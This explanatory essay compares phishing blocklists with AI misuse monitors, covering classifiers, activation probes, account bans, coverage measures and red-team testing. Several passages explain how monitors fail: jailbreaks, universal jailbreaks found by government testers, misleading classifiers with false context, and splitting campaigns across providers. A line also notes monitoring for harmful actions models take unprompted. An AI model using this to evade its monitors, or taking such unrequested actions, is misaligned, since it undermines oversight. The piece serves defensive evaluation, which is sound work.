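# What phishing blocklists teach about monitoring AI models for misuse

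## How phishing blocklists and AI misuse monitors work

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker imitates a trusted organisation, such as a bank or email provider, to get people to hand over passwords, card numbers or other personal data. The imitation is usually a website. Web browsers guard against these sites with blocklists, which are lists of web addresses that their operators consider harmful. A browser checks the blocklist before showing a page and, if the address is on it, shows a warning instead.

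AI developers have a related problem because some users want help with computer break-ins, fraud or biological weapons. Developers run misuse monitors to catch them. A misuse monitor ("monitor" for short) is any system that checks requests to an AI model, the model's answers or its users' accounts for signs of harmful use.

Both defences look for a small amount of abuse in a very large amount of ordinary activity, and in both cases abusers change their methods when something stops working. *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro, 2019) recounts that researchers were studying how well blocklists protect people from phishing emails as early as 2007. AI monitors are much newer, and most public knowledge about them comes from the developers who run them. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers,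 still described such protections as nascent. How much of the phishing research applies to AI monitors depends on how similarly the two systems work.

### From phishing site to browser warning

In spearphishing, attackers tailor their messages to a few valuable targets. Blocklists mainly address large-scale phishing, in which an attacker sends the same bait to many people and profits from volume. *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020), a study of how browser blocklists respond to new phishing sites, describes how a large-scale attack usually runs.

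A phishing attack starts with a phishing kit, a ready-made package of files for setting up a phishing site, often with built-in ways to evade detection. Attackers can get kits from underground sellers, so they need little skill. They also need a server, and many break into somebody else's. Suppose an attacker breaks into a small florist's website and copies a fake bank page into one of its folders. The blocklist operator has to block the fake page without blocking the rest of the florist's site. Some kits create many folders under one domain (the registered name of a website), and each folder needs its own entry on the list.

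The attacker then sends out a lure, an email or text message with a link to the page. The attacker typically claims there is an urgent problem, such as a billing error. The link often goes through a redirect, such as one from a link-shortening service, that forwards the visitor to the florist's folder. A spam filter that has only the final address on record will have trouble recognising the link. Visitors who believe the page is real type in their passwords, which the attacker collects. With more advanced kits, the attacker also asks for financial and personal details, and some kits are built to intercept one-time login codes as the victim enters them.

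The blocklist operator can't act against the fake bank page until it learns that the page exists. Researchers call this step discovery, meaning whether the defender ever sees an item of abuse. A customer of the real bank may forward the email to the bank, which passes the page's address to the blocklists, either directly or through a security company. Operators also find suspicious addresses by monitoring spam, web traffic, website content and server configurations. At the time of *PhishTime*, most lists accepted only an address, though a few reporting channels also took evidence such as a screenshot.

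The operator then sends a crawler, an automated visitor that inspects the suspected page. A report alone is weak grounds for an entry, since a mistake would put a warning in front of a legitimate website. The crawler requests the page from the attacker's server much as a browser would, and the operator's software classifies what comes back. (A server that recognises the crawler can send it something harmless, an evasion technique that researchers call cloaking.)

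If the verdict is phishing, the address goes on the list, and browsers get the new entry when they next update their copy. After that, anyone who follows the lure in a browser that uses the list sees the warning. Email providers can use the same entry to filter out messages containing the address. The fake page stays on the florist's server until somebody removes it, and people whose browsers use a different list can still reach it.

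Google Safe Browsing has by far the widest reach of these lists. It protects Chrome, Safari and Firefox, and Oest and colleagues put its share in December 2019 at about 80 percent of desktop users and 92 percent of mobile users. Microsoft SmartScreen, which protects Edge and its predecessor Internet Explorer, accounted for about 13 percent of desktop users. Other collections do not belong to a browser maker and serve largely as feeds for other defenders, such as antivirus companies and email providers:

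- PhishTank, which launched in 2006, takes suspected addresses from the public and lets its community vote on each one. Its downloadable list typically held around 23,000 addresses when Bell and colleagues used it.
- OpenPhish, which launched in 2014, finds phishing sites with automated algorithms. Its list typically held around 5,000.
- The eCrime Exchange is a service of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. Members use it to share phishing addresses with one another.

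### Looking up an address by its shortened hash

The simplest way to check an address is to send it to the blocklist operator and wait for a reply. Google's Safe Browsing offers this method, but it gives Google the full address of every page the software checks. Safe Browsing also offers a more private method that uses hashes.

A hash is the output of a mathematical function that turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Safe Browsing uses the function SHA-256, whose outputs are 32 bytes long. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives an entirely different one. Google's *Local Database*, a page in the Safe Browsing documentation, explains that the browser stores the list as a set of these hashes, usually shortened to their first four bytes. A shortened hash is called a prefix.

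When a user clicks on the link to the fake bank, the check goes like this:

1. The browser puts the address into a standard form, so that different ways of writing the same address give the same result.
2. It derives several shorter forms of the address, running from the full address down to the bare domain, as a post titled *Update API* in a Google discussion group describes. For the fake bank they include the page itself, the folder it sits in and the florist's whole site.
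3. It computes the hash of each form and compares the first four bytes with the prefixes in its local copy of the list.
4. If no prefix matches, the page loads. If one does, the browser sends that prefix to Google, which returns the full hashes of all the threats on its list that begin with it.
5. The browser compares the full hashes. If one of them matches as well, it shows the warning.

The shorter forms let the operator list just the folder on the florist's site and leave the rest open, or list an entire domain when the attacker owns it.

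The second comparison is necessary because four bytes have only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, too few to identify an address. In one week of September 2017, according to Bell and colleagues, Google's list covered 573,433 phishing sites and 500,245 malware sites, a little over a million in total. If each site took up one prefix, the hash of a random harmless address would match a prefix on the list about once in 4,000 tries. That is too often to justify a warning on the first match, but rare enough that the browser seldom has to contact Google. When it does, Google receives only a prefix that a huge number of possible addresses share. Newer versions of Safe Browsing can also check an address with Google in real time, unless the address is on a downloaded list of sites that are probably harmless.

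A lookup of this kind only checks whether an address matches one that the operator has already judged to be phishing. The operator makes that judgment when it examines the page, and every browser that uses the list then relies on the same judgment.

### From a request to an account ban

Suppose now that a user asks an AI model to write a program that exploits a security hole in another company's server. The user may be a criminal, or a tester whom that company has hired to look for weaknesses. The model runs on machines under the developer's control, so the request arrives there and the answer leaves from there. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and then the developer sees none of this.)

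Developers distinguish protections inside the model from protections in the system around it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 review from the AI policy research institute GovAI, divides the protections around a deployed model into monitoring and access control. Several layers of protection apply to a request, and their exact order varies by developer.

In the **input check**, a classifier examines the request. A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a text or exchange is to be harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks every conversation only for whether it touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry, the areas where the company applies its strictest safeguards. If it does, a slower and more capable model examines it more closely.

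Anthropic builds classifiers from its Claude models and can run several at once, each to detect a specific type of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer away from the harmful part instead of ending the conversation. The company also compares hashes of images that users upload with databases of known child sexual abuse material. This layer is the most similar to a phishing blocklist because it recognises only material that somebody has already identified, while the classifiers have to classify each new exchange.

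Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, so a model may refuse without any help from a monitor. OpenAI can also switch GPT-6 Astra to a more cautious setting for accounts it considers higher risk, and the model then refuses most "dual-use" requests, those with both defensive and offensive purposes. OpenAI bases this switch on reputation, meaning the account's history and identity, rather than on the content of the request. In biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from its classifiers so that both are less likely to fail in the same way.

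Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say they turned to monitors because training alone has not made refusals reliable enough. Their paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describes work at Google DeepMind.

**Activation probe.** A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, the activations, on the way to its answer. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. The simplest version has a single learned list of weights, *w*, as long as the list of activations, *x*, for one token. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives one number per token, and then takes the average over all *n* tokens:

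score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The developer chooses a threshold, and any score above it counts as a flag. Averaging over a long document can hide a short harmful passage, so Kramár and colleagues also built probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text.

Probes add little computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway and the probe's own calculation is small. Running a second language model of similar ability over every request could double the cost of the service. Developers therefore often use a probe for the first screening. In the design that Kramár and colleagues recommend, requests with very low probe scores pass, those with very high scores are flagged, and only those in between go to a large language model for a decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a somewhat different design for detecting harmful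 cyber use. A probe screens all traffic, everything it flags goes to a separate language model, and the decision to block draws on both results.

**Output check.** Monitors also examine the answer, which can reveal more about misuse than the request did. After GPT-6 Astra's fast classifier escalates a conversation, a specially trained reasoning model classifies the answer using OpenAI's catalogue of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a probe that runs while the model is generating the answer. If the model's activations suggest that harmful content is about to appear, the system pauses the text until a separate check either confirms the suspicion and ends the answer or lets it continue. Anthropic has also used a milder response, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by sending a broad range of biology questions for Claude Fable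 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

These four layers are synchronous, meaning they act before the developer delivers the answer. This is less clear-cut when text appears word by word, because the user may have read the beginning by the time a probe interrupts the rest.

**Asynchronous review** examines stored traffic after the user has the answer. It is meant to catch some misuse that isn't visible in a single exchange. In planning for cyberattacks, OpenAI assumes that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions and accounts, into something harmful. The phishing literature has a useful word, "campaign", for a set of sites, requests or accounts that the same attacker runs for one purpose.

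To find campaigns, Anthropic uses software to summarise individual exchanges, then analyses the summaries for patterns across an account. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity and compare them with outside reports about known attackers. This work requires keeping records, and users of Claude Fable 5 had to accept that Anthropic would retain their data for 30 days.

**Account action.** With enough evidence, the developer can act against the account. OpenAI lists several steps short of a ban, including extra monitoring, a stricter blocking configuration and loss of access to the most advanced cyber or biology capabilities. Many people reach a model through another company's product, and banning that company would cut off all of its customers. OpenAI therefore lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person.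 Account action affects only what the user does afterwards.

Accounts can also gain permissions. The hired tester might apply for a trusted access programme, in which the developer verifies a user's identity or organisation and then relaxes some of the blocks. The model can stay the same. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that they differ in their safeguards. Fable is open to the public, with stricter blocks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos is available to vetted users.

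OpenAI runs a separate monitor for misalignment, which looks for harmful actions the model takes that the user didn't ask for. Misuse monitors look for users who intend harm.

### Right and wrong verdicts

Researchers use the same terms for both systems' verdicts. A flag on a harmful item is a true positive, and a flag on a harmless item is a false positive. A harmful item that gets through is a false negative, or a miss, and a harmless item that gets through is a true negative. An entry for the folder with the fake bank would be a true positive. If the operator listed the florist's entire website, every page about flowers would be a false positive.

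Four measures build on these terms:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the system wrongly flags, or false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives.
- The **base rate** is the share of all items that are in fact harmful.
- **Coverage** is the share of discovered abuse that the system flags while it is still active. A list that adds the fake bank after the attacker has taken it down protects nobody, and that entry does not count.
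- **Time to detection** is the delay between the start of abuse and its detection. Studies start the clock at different events. Oest and colleagues define the speed of a blocklist from the moment it discovers an address, while Bell and colleagues count from the first public tweet that contains the address.

All of this assumes that someone can tell which items are harmful. That is usually possible with phishing, because a page that poses as a bank and collects passwords has no innocent explanation. For AI requests, the answer depends partly on the developer's policy. Anthropic defines false positives as uses that a classifier "is not intended to block", and developers intend to block some work that is often legitimate. OpenAI, for example, restricts large-scale vulnerability research for users outside its trusted access programme. If this restriction blocks the hired tester, the developer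 can count the block as correct even though the tester meant no harm. False positive rates from different developers may therefore measure different things.

### The two systems side by side

| | Phishing blocklist | AI misuse monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What the system judges | A web page, in order to list its address | A request, the model's answer and, over time, the behaviour of an account |
| Who controls it | The attacker, on their own server or one they have broken into | The user writes the request; the developer's model produces the answer |
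| Who suffers the harm | The visitor who enters a password, and the organisation that the site imitates | Usually someone outside the conversation |
| Who sees the content | Anyone who receives the page from the attacker's server; the operator sees what its crawler gets | The user and the developer's automated systems, and in some cases the developer's staff |
| What a block does | Puts a warning in place of the page; the site stays online | Withholds or cuts off the answer, and may count against the account |
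| What happens after a miss | The site goes on collecting data, but a later entry still protects later visitors | The user keeps the answer; the developer can only restrict future use |

The main structural difference is that a blocklist operator must fetch the content from the attacker's server, while an AI developer has the full exchange on its own systems from the start. The developer receives the request and produces the answer itself. The operator may never hear of a phishing site, and when it does, the attacker controls what the server sends to the crawler. A user of an AI model can disguise what a request is for, but cannot send one text to the model and a different one to the monitor.

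In other respects the developer is worse off. A crawler that obtains the real phishing page has collected most of the evidence needed, because the page itself is used to commit the crime. A request for exploit code is only one step towards a possible crime, and the developer can't see what the user does with the code.

The two systems also differ in who sees the block. A browser warning goes to the intended victim, who has good reason to welcome it, whereas a refusal or blocked answer goes to the person under suspicion, who learns immediately that the attempt failed and can rephrase it.

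## Coverage: how much abuse a monitor catches

A blocklist can miss a phishing site because its operator never discovers the site or because the operator discovers it but doesn't flag it. The share of all phishing sites that the list blocks is the discovery rate multiplied by coverage, the share of discovered sites that are flagged. Suppose an operator discovers 60 percent of phishing sites and flags 93 percent of those. The list then blocks 0.60 × 0.93 = 0.558, or about 56 percent, of all phishing sites. A perfect classifier would raise that only to 60 percent, because the operator never discovered most of the sites it missed. Discovering 90 percent of sites, with the same coverage, would raise it to about 84 percent.

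Researchers who check live phishing sites against a blocklist usually measure the product of two rates, the share of sites the operator discovers and the share of those it flags, since they can't tell which of the missing sites the operator has seen. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2024) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of each. The researchers searched a public stream of newly certified websites for phishing and checked what they found against Google Safe Browsing. It flagged 51 percent of 1,595 ordinary phishing sites at first. The researchers reported the ones it had missed, and within a week the share rose to 84 percent. If Safe Browsing flags 84 percent of the sites Google knows about, Google would have needed to know about roughly 60 percent of the 1,595 sites to produce the first figure (0.60 × 0.84 ≈ 0.50). The true discovery rate was probably higher, since Google may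 have already known of some sites but not yet judged them.

### Measuring coverage with artificial phishing sites

Oest and colleagues measured coverage separately from discovery by building their own phishing sites and reporting them to the blocklist operators. Their method, PhishTime, has two stages.

In January 2019 the researchers began by collecting 4,393 addresses of live phishing pages that imitated PayPal, some from the eCrime Exchange and some from emails that people had forwarded to PayPal. Many addresses appeared in only one source, which suggests that neither covers all phishing. The researchers reported any page that the blocklists had not yet flagged and discarded those that a list then blocked within two hours. This removed pages that the operators could recognise but had not known about. The researchers examined the remaining 183 pages by hand to learn how the attackers had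 avoided detection. No list flagged 96 of these pages before they went offline, and ten stayed online unflagged for more than a week.

For the second stage, the researchers built 2,862 harmless phishing sites, some of which used the attackers' evasion methods, and launched them in six rounds starting in May 2019. Every site copied PayPal's login page, with the company's permission. The sites stored nothing that visitors typed, and only anti-phishing organisations received the full addresses.

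Blocklists also judge a site by clues such as the age of its domain, so the researchers kept these clues as uniform as possible. Except in an experiment on re-used domains, each site had a fresh .com domain made of random English words. The researchers had registered these domains six months earlier through the same large registrar. They launched each round at about the same time of day. Their monitoring computers received only a harmless page, so that the checks would not give a site away.

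To give the baseline sites the best chance of being discovered, the researchers reported them directly to Google and the APWG. They also emailed the sites' addresses to PhishTank, PayPal, the security company Netcraft and the US government's computer emergency team. For the next seven days, 40 virtual machines checked at least every ten minutes whether six desktop browsers showed a warning.

The baseline group had 54 sites per round, none of which used evasion. The researchers chose this number to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between groups. The table gives the share of baseline sites that each list flagged within the seven days.

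| Round (2019) | Safe Browsing, desktop | Safe Browsing, mobile Chrome and Safari | SmartScreen | Opera, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| July | 100.0% | 55.6% | 100.0% | 70.4% |
| September | 64.8% | 13.0% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| October | 98.1% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 64.8% |
| November | 100.0% | 13.0% | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| December | 100.0% | 70.4% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
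| Overall, as published | 92.9% | 57.8% | 93.2% | 60.5% |

(A plain average of the six rounds differs slightly from the published figure for desktop Safe Browsing, at 93.8 percent, and more for mobile, at 50.3 percent.)

The overall figure of about 93 percent is lower than the rate in a typical month because nearly all the misses came in September. In the other five rounds, Safe Browsing and SmartScreen caught every baseline site or all but one.

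Mobile Chrome and Safari did much worse, even though they also use Safe Browsing. They warned about only some of the sites on the desktop list, and the researchers could not work out how Google chose which ones. Saving mobile data had once been a reason for a shorter list, but the test phone was on Wi-Fi. Google acknowledged the gap and said it was working on it. Mobile Firefox always used the full list and matched the desktop result. Opera's mobile browser flagged 3.7 percent, and Opera added new sources of phishing reports after hearing the results.

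These are close to best-case figures, because real attackers often use evasion and most victims don't report directly to Google, as the researchers did. But parts of the design may have made the sites harder to detect. The sites had no victims whose browsers might have noticed something suspicious, and their random addresses contained none of the misleading words that can give phishing away. All the sites imitated one company, so results for other brands could differ.

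### The fall in September 2019

In the September round, Safe Browsing's desktop coverage dropped to 64.8 percent, and coverage on the other lists fell too. The researchers first checked for a mistake of their own by confirming that all their reports had arrived and then rerunning the baseline test on domains from earlier rounds. The rerun gave the same poor result.

Crawler visits had also fallen. The average baseline site received 286 requests in September, against at least 1,566 in every other round. In some rounds, the researchers reported a separate group of sites to PayPal alone, which helped them narrow down the cause. Safe Browsing flagged 44.4 percent of that group in May but only 9.3 percent in September, when most of the sites did not receive the crawler visits that normally followed a report to PayPal.

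The researchers concluded that a failure in PayPal's detection system was a key cause, though they couldn't rule out others. The failure had apparently weakened protection in several browsers made by other companies. PayPal acknowledged the problem and fixed it.

An operator that looked only at its own list might have missed the fault, because a drop in new entries can also mean fewer attacks. Oest and colleagues knew how many sites they had launched, and they could compare their results with those from the same test in May and July. A single test in either month would have suggested that desktop coverage was perfect.

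### Scams that do not look like phishing

The PhishTime sites were easy to recognise because they copied the login page of one of the most frequently imitated companies. Coverage is much lower for fraud that looks different.

Saha Roy, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Risks of NFT Promotion Scams*, studied websites that defraud buyers of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain records that mark who owns a digital item such as a picture. They checked each site every ten minutes for a week after it first appeared on Twitter. Safe Browsing flagged 18.8 percent of the NFT scams, compared with 79.9 percent of an equally large sample of ordinary phishing sites. (A table in the same paper gives 23.3 and 84.1 percent, which leaves the gap almost unchanged.)

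An ordinary phishing page has fields for a password or card number. The NFT phishing sites had no such fields and instead asked visitors to connect a cryptocurrency wallet and approve full access to it. Many detectors compare a page with a list of commonly imitated brands, but new NFT collections appear too quickly to keep such a list current. Cheap domain endings are often a warning sign, but honest artists who sell NFTs use them too.

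Four existing research detectors found between 18 and 41 percent of the NFT phishing sites in a test set. A classifier that the researchers trained on NFT phishing sites found 98 percent. Most of these sites were therefore recognisable, but only by a detector trained on that type. "Rug pulls", in which the seller vanishes with the buyers' money, are harder to detect because the project is nearly identical to an honest one until the sale. The blocklists flagged none of the 31 rug pulls in the study.

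Unfamiliar hosting can lower coverage even when the page is ordinary phishing. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains*, Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh examined 31,405 phishing pages that attackers had built with free website services and that appeared on Twitter and Facebook between November 2022 and May 2023. Safe Browsing flagged 60 percent of the pages on Weebly, a popular service, and 24 percent of those on Yolasite, a smaller one. Coverage was also low on Google Sites, at 25 percent, so popularity does not fully explain the differences. The paper puts overall coverage for the free services at 18 percent, compared with 74 percent for phishing on attackers' own domains, but its figures for individual services imply an overall rate of about 45 percent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

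Part of this gap exists because phishing pages on free services are harder to find. Such a page uses the service's own security certificate, so it does not appear as a new entry in the public certificate logs that defenders search for phishing. Google had indexed only about 4 percent of an earlier set of these pages. They are also harder to recognise, because attackers and honest users build their pages from the same templates.

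Recent measurements show the same weakness. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to search newly certified domains in October 2026 and confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand. At least one of four protection tools flagged 61.2 percent of the sites that stole login details, but only 17.4 percent of the others, which included fake shops and investment schemes. Google Safe Browsing flagged 16.3 percent of all the sites at first and 33.0 percent within seven days of the researchers' reports. Google had received every site's address by then, so a failure to find the sites can't alone explain why two-thirds were still unflagged, although some had gone offline. *Anansi* (2026) found 15.6 percent of a sample of 135 fake-job sites on Google's list.

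### What an AI developer can discover

AI developers have a large advantage over blocklist operators in discovery, because they already have the full exchange for any model they host. Nearly all of their misses on these models are therefore failures of detection. A blocklist operator with the same access to phishing sites would not need reports from the public.

The developer has this advantage only on its own service, because it can't see requests to a competitor's model or to an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer. In tests of cyber abilities, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A user whom one developer blocks can therefore switch to an unmonitored model whose cyber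 abilities are several months behind those of leading closed models.

One developer's coverage is a poor guide to AI misuse as a whole. If 70 percent of attempts at some kind of misuse went through monitored services, and the monitors caught 93 percent of those, about 35 percent of all attempts would still go uncaught. An attacker can also split a campaign across several companies' services, so that each company sees only a part, which may look harmless by itself.

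### How well detectors recognise harmful requests

Companies sell specialised detectors that other businesses can place in front of an AI model. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five of these detectors with six general language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each general model a short instruction to answer 1 if a request was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

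The test had 330 plainly harmful requests from 11 categories, 330 benign ones and 330 borderline ones. The researchers also turned them into more than 5,000 jailbreaks, which are requests that someone has reworded or disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They combined the results in one score:

score = ¼ × (share of plain harmful requests caught) + ¼ × (share of harmful jailbreaks caught) + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

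A detector that never flagged anything would score 0.5, so the lower scores are worse than they look. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. It caught about 87 percent of both the plain requests and the jailbreaks, and flagged 1.5 percent of benign requests. All six general models scored higher than all five products. NVIDIA's NeMo, the best product, caught nearly as much as GPT-4 but flagged 19 percent of benign requests. It also relied on a general model, GPT-3.5.

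ProtectAI's LLM Guard caught about 80 percent of the jailbreaks but less than 1 percent of the plain harmful requests. (Judging by the paper's breakdown by category, its summary table appears to swap the headings of these two columns.) The product seems to have detected the usual form of a jailbreak rather than harm, much as a phishing detector may detect a password field rather than fraud. However, LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard, which had similar trouble, were designed mainly to detect jailbreaks.

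Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse depends mostly on a model's general ability. Their comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because they used it for the first round of labelling. They also ran the tests in early 2025, on models that developers have since replaced. General models also did poorly in some categories. GPT-4 caught every request in the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 30 percent of the harmful requests for expert advice.

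A monitor can catch harmful requests that a model fails to refuse, even when the monitor is the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30 percent of the requests that it classified as harmful in a separate check, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

Newer work confirms that detectors struggle with unfamiliar inputs. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available detection models on prompts from public collections and on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. It may have seen some of the public prompts in training. A model from IBM's Granite Guardian family lost only 6.5 points, so a large drop isn't inevitable. The new set was small and consisted almost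 entirely of harmful requests with a professional or otherwise misleading framing, so part of the drop may reflect harder prompts.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for general models. It reports that single detection models struggled on 32,460 examples in 15 categories of harm, because different threats call for different dividing lines between harmful and harmless. A system that sent each request to a specialised detector did better, including on data unlike its training data. This is at least partly compatible with the earlier result, because developers can build several specialised classifiers from one capable general model, as Anthropic does with Claude.

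Coverage thus drops for unfamiliar abuse in both fields. These results are weaker evidence of how much abuse the leading developers' own monitors catch, because neither Mariaccia and colleagues nor Young tested those monitors.

### Why the number of caught cases is not coverage

PhishTime could report percentages because the researchers had built the sites and knew how many there were. In real use, the total includes abuse that the monitor missed, and nobody has a list of the misses.

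The number of accounts a developer bans doesn't show what share of abuse its monitor catches. Suppose a developer announces that it has banned 1,000 accounts for attempted fraud. It caught 91 percent of the accounts attempting fraud if there were 1,100 of them, but only 10 percent if there were 10,000. If the count rises to 2,000 the next year, the monitor may have improved, fraud may have doubled, or the developer may have changed its definition of fraud.

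A developer can estimate how much abuse a monitor misses by having people review a random sample of the traffic it passed. This is difficult when abuse is rare. For example, a system studied by Kaur and colleagues judged 548,755 websites harmless. The researchers checked 2,000 of these at random and found one scam. Scaled up, that suggests about 274 missed scams, which would mean the system caught 94 percent. But an estimate based on one case is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 misses to about 1,500, which corresponds to coverage from over 99 percent down to 73 percent.

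Human reviewers also make mistakes. In another part of the study, two trained reviewers had up to two minutes for each of 60 known scam sites. They correctly identified 37, could not decide on 13 and judged 10 to be harmless. Reviewers of AI traffic would often face a harder task, because the text of a request may not reveal what the user intends.

A developer can also test its monitor on requests it has labelled in advance. This gives a clear percentage caught, but only for misuse that somebody thought to include.

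### What a single miss costs

Whether blocking 93 percent is enough depends on how the harm is spread across attacks. Large-scale phishing causes many losses, most of them small compared with the total. If a blocklist stops 93 percent of 10,000 equally damaging sites before anyone visits them, it prevents about 93 percent of the damage, so it is useful even though 700 sites get through. The same reasoning applies to much AI misuse, such as help with writing scam messages.

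However, Oest and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small fraction of phishing sites caused most of the damage. The 183 pages that avoided prompt blocking made up only 4 percent of their own sample, but could account for a much larger share of the victims.

For misuse that could kill many people, such as help with a biological weapon, the important quantity is the chance that even one attempt succeeds. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability *c*, and *n* attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one gets through is

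1 − *c*ⁿ

With *c* = 0.93, this comes to 52 percent for ten attempts and 97 percent for fifty. Keeping the risk below 1 percent over fifty attempts would require a monitor that catches 99.98 percent of them.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a dangerous project may need many answers from the model. Suppose it takes 20 harmful exchanges from the same account, and the developer bans the account at the first flag. A monitor that catches only 20 percent of such exchanges would still stop the user about 99 percent of the time, since the chance of passing all 20 checks is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. Coverage of whole campaigns can therefore be much higher than coverage of single requests, if the developer can connect the requests to one user.

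Assuming that checks are independent can also make a monitor look better than it is. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found "universal jailbreaks" in its classifiers, methods that work for many different harmful requests. Someone with such a method can pass the twentieth check as easily as the first. A monitor that catches 93 percent of ordinary attempts might catch almost none of that person's.

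A high average catch rate is therefore weak reassurance when one successful attack could be catastrophic. In those cases, the developer also needs to know how hard it is for a skilled and persistent attacker to find a method that keeps working.

### Outside tests of AI monitors

Anyone can load a page in Chrome and see whether a warning appears. Oest and colleagues needed Google's cooperation to send reports automatically, but they could observe the results as ordinary users. Outsiders can observe much less of an AI monitor. When a model declines a request, they may not know whether a monitor intervened or the model refused on its own, and they can't see asynchronous review unless it leads to action against their account. Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the main AI companies' in-house monitors and knew of no public evaluation of them.

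The nearest equivalent to PhishTime is testing by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic, both tested successive versions of its classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic gave them models with no safeguards, partial safeguards and full safeguards, along with internal documentation and the classifiers' live scores. They found ways to mislead the classifiers with false context and to disguise harmful text, and built automated tools that strengthened weak attacks. Anthropic fixed specific weaknesses, and in one case redesigned the safeguards because a patch would not have removed the underlying problem.

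This testing goes deeper than PhishTime did, and it has also continued over time. Unlike PhishTime, it aims to find any way past the classifiers, which suits misuse where one success could be catastrophic. It does not produce a coverage rate, and Anthropic's account gives none. To notice a silent failure like the one in September 2019, someone would have to send the same set of requests to the deployed system regularly and compare the results.

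Such a test is harder to run safely on an AI model than on a blocklist. A fake PayPal page that stores no passwords does no harm if the blocklist misses it, but if a monitor misses a real request for weapons instructions, the tester may receive real instructions. Testers could limit the danger by agreeing with the developer on harmless topics for the monitor to treat as forbidden during the test, but they would learn mainly whether the system was working, and much less about how well it recognises real misuse.

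Outside testing also depends on the developers' consent. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They also point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill.

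## Time to detection: how much harm comes first

Flagging a phishing site in its last hour raises a blocklist's coverage as much as flagging it in its first, even if nearly all the victims have already entered their passwords.

The delay has three parts. Suppose the fake bank page on the florist's server goes live at 9:00 and the first victims arrive soon afterwards. The operator learns of the page at 17:00, when a customer of the real bank forwards the email, so the discovery delay is eight hours. The crawler then inspects the page, and the operator reaches a verdict 50 minutes later, at 17:50. Browsers that keep a local copy of the list receive the new entry at 18:20, after a distribution delay of half an hour. Until then, their users see no warning when they follow the link.

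### A formula for the harm prevented

Coverage and delay combine in a simple formula:

S = *c* × (1 − F(*d*))

S is the share of harm that the defence prevents, *c* is the share of attacks it covers, and *d* is the delay before it takes effect. F(*d*) is the share of an attack's total harm that has already happened by then. It rises from 0 at the start of the attack to 1 at the end. If a list covers 93 percent of attacks but half the harm comes before the warning, it prevents about 47 percent of the harm (0.93 × 0.5 = 0.465).

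The formula assumes that everyone who sees a warning turns back, and that the attacks the list misses are no more harmful than the ones it catches. F(*d*) must also describe the harm that would occur without the defence, which is hard to observe while the defence is running. Like coverage, S leaves out attacks that the operator never discovers.

The value of *d* depends on the event it is measured from. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), a study of phishing domains, reports a median of 42.4 days between a domain's registration and its appearance on the APWG's list. Nobody is at risk for much of that time, because attackers may leave a new domain idle for weeks, and a domain they have broken into may have hosted a legitimate website for years.

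Researchers also have to decide how to count an address that attackers send out repeatedly. Suppose someone tweets a phishing link on day 0 and again on days 18 and 19, and the blocklist adds it on day 20. Users were exposed for 20 days, but the average delay across the three tweets is less than 8 days. Bell and colleagues criticised a 2010 study for averaging across tweets in this way. Counting from the first tweet, they found that Safe Browsing listed many addresses within six hours but took at least 20 days to list many others.

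### Slow lists and short attacks

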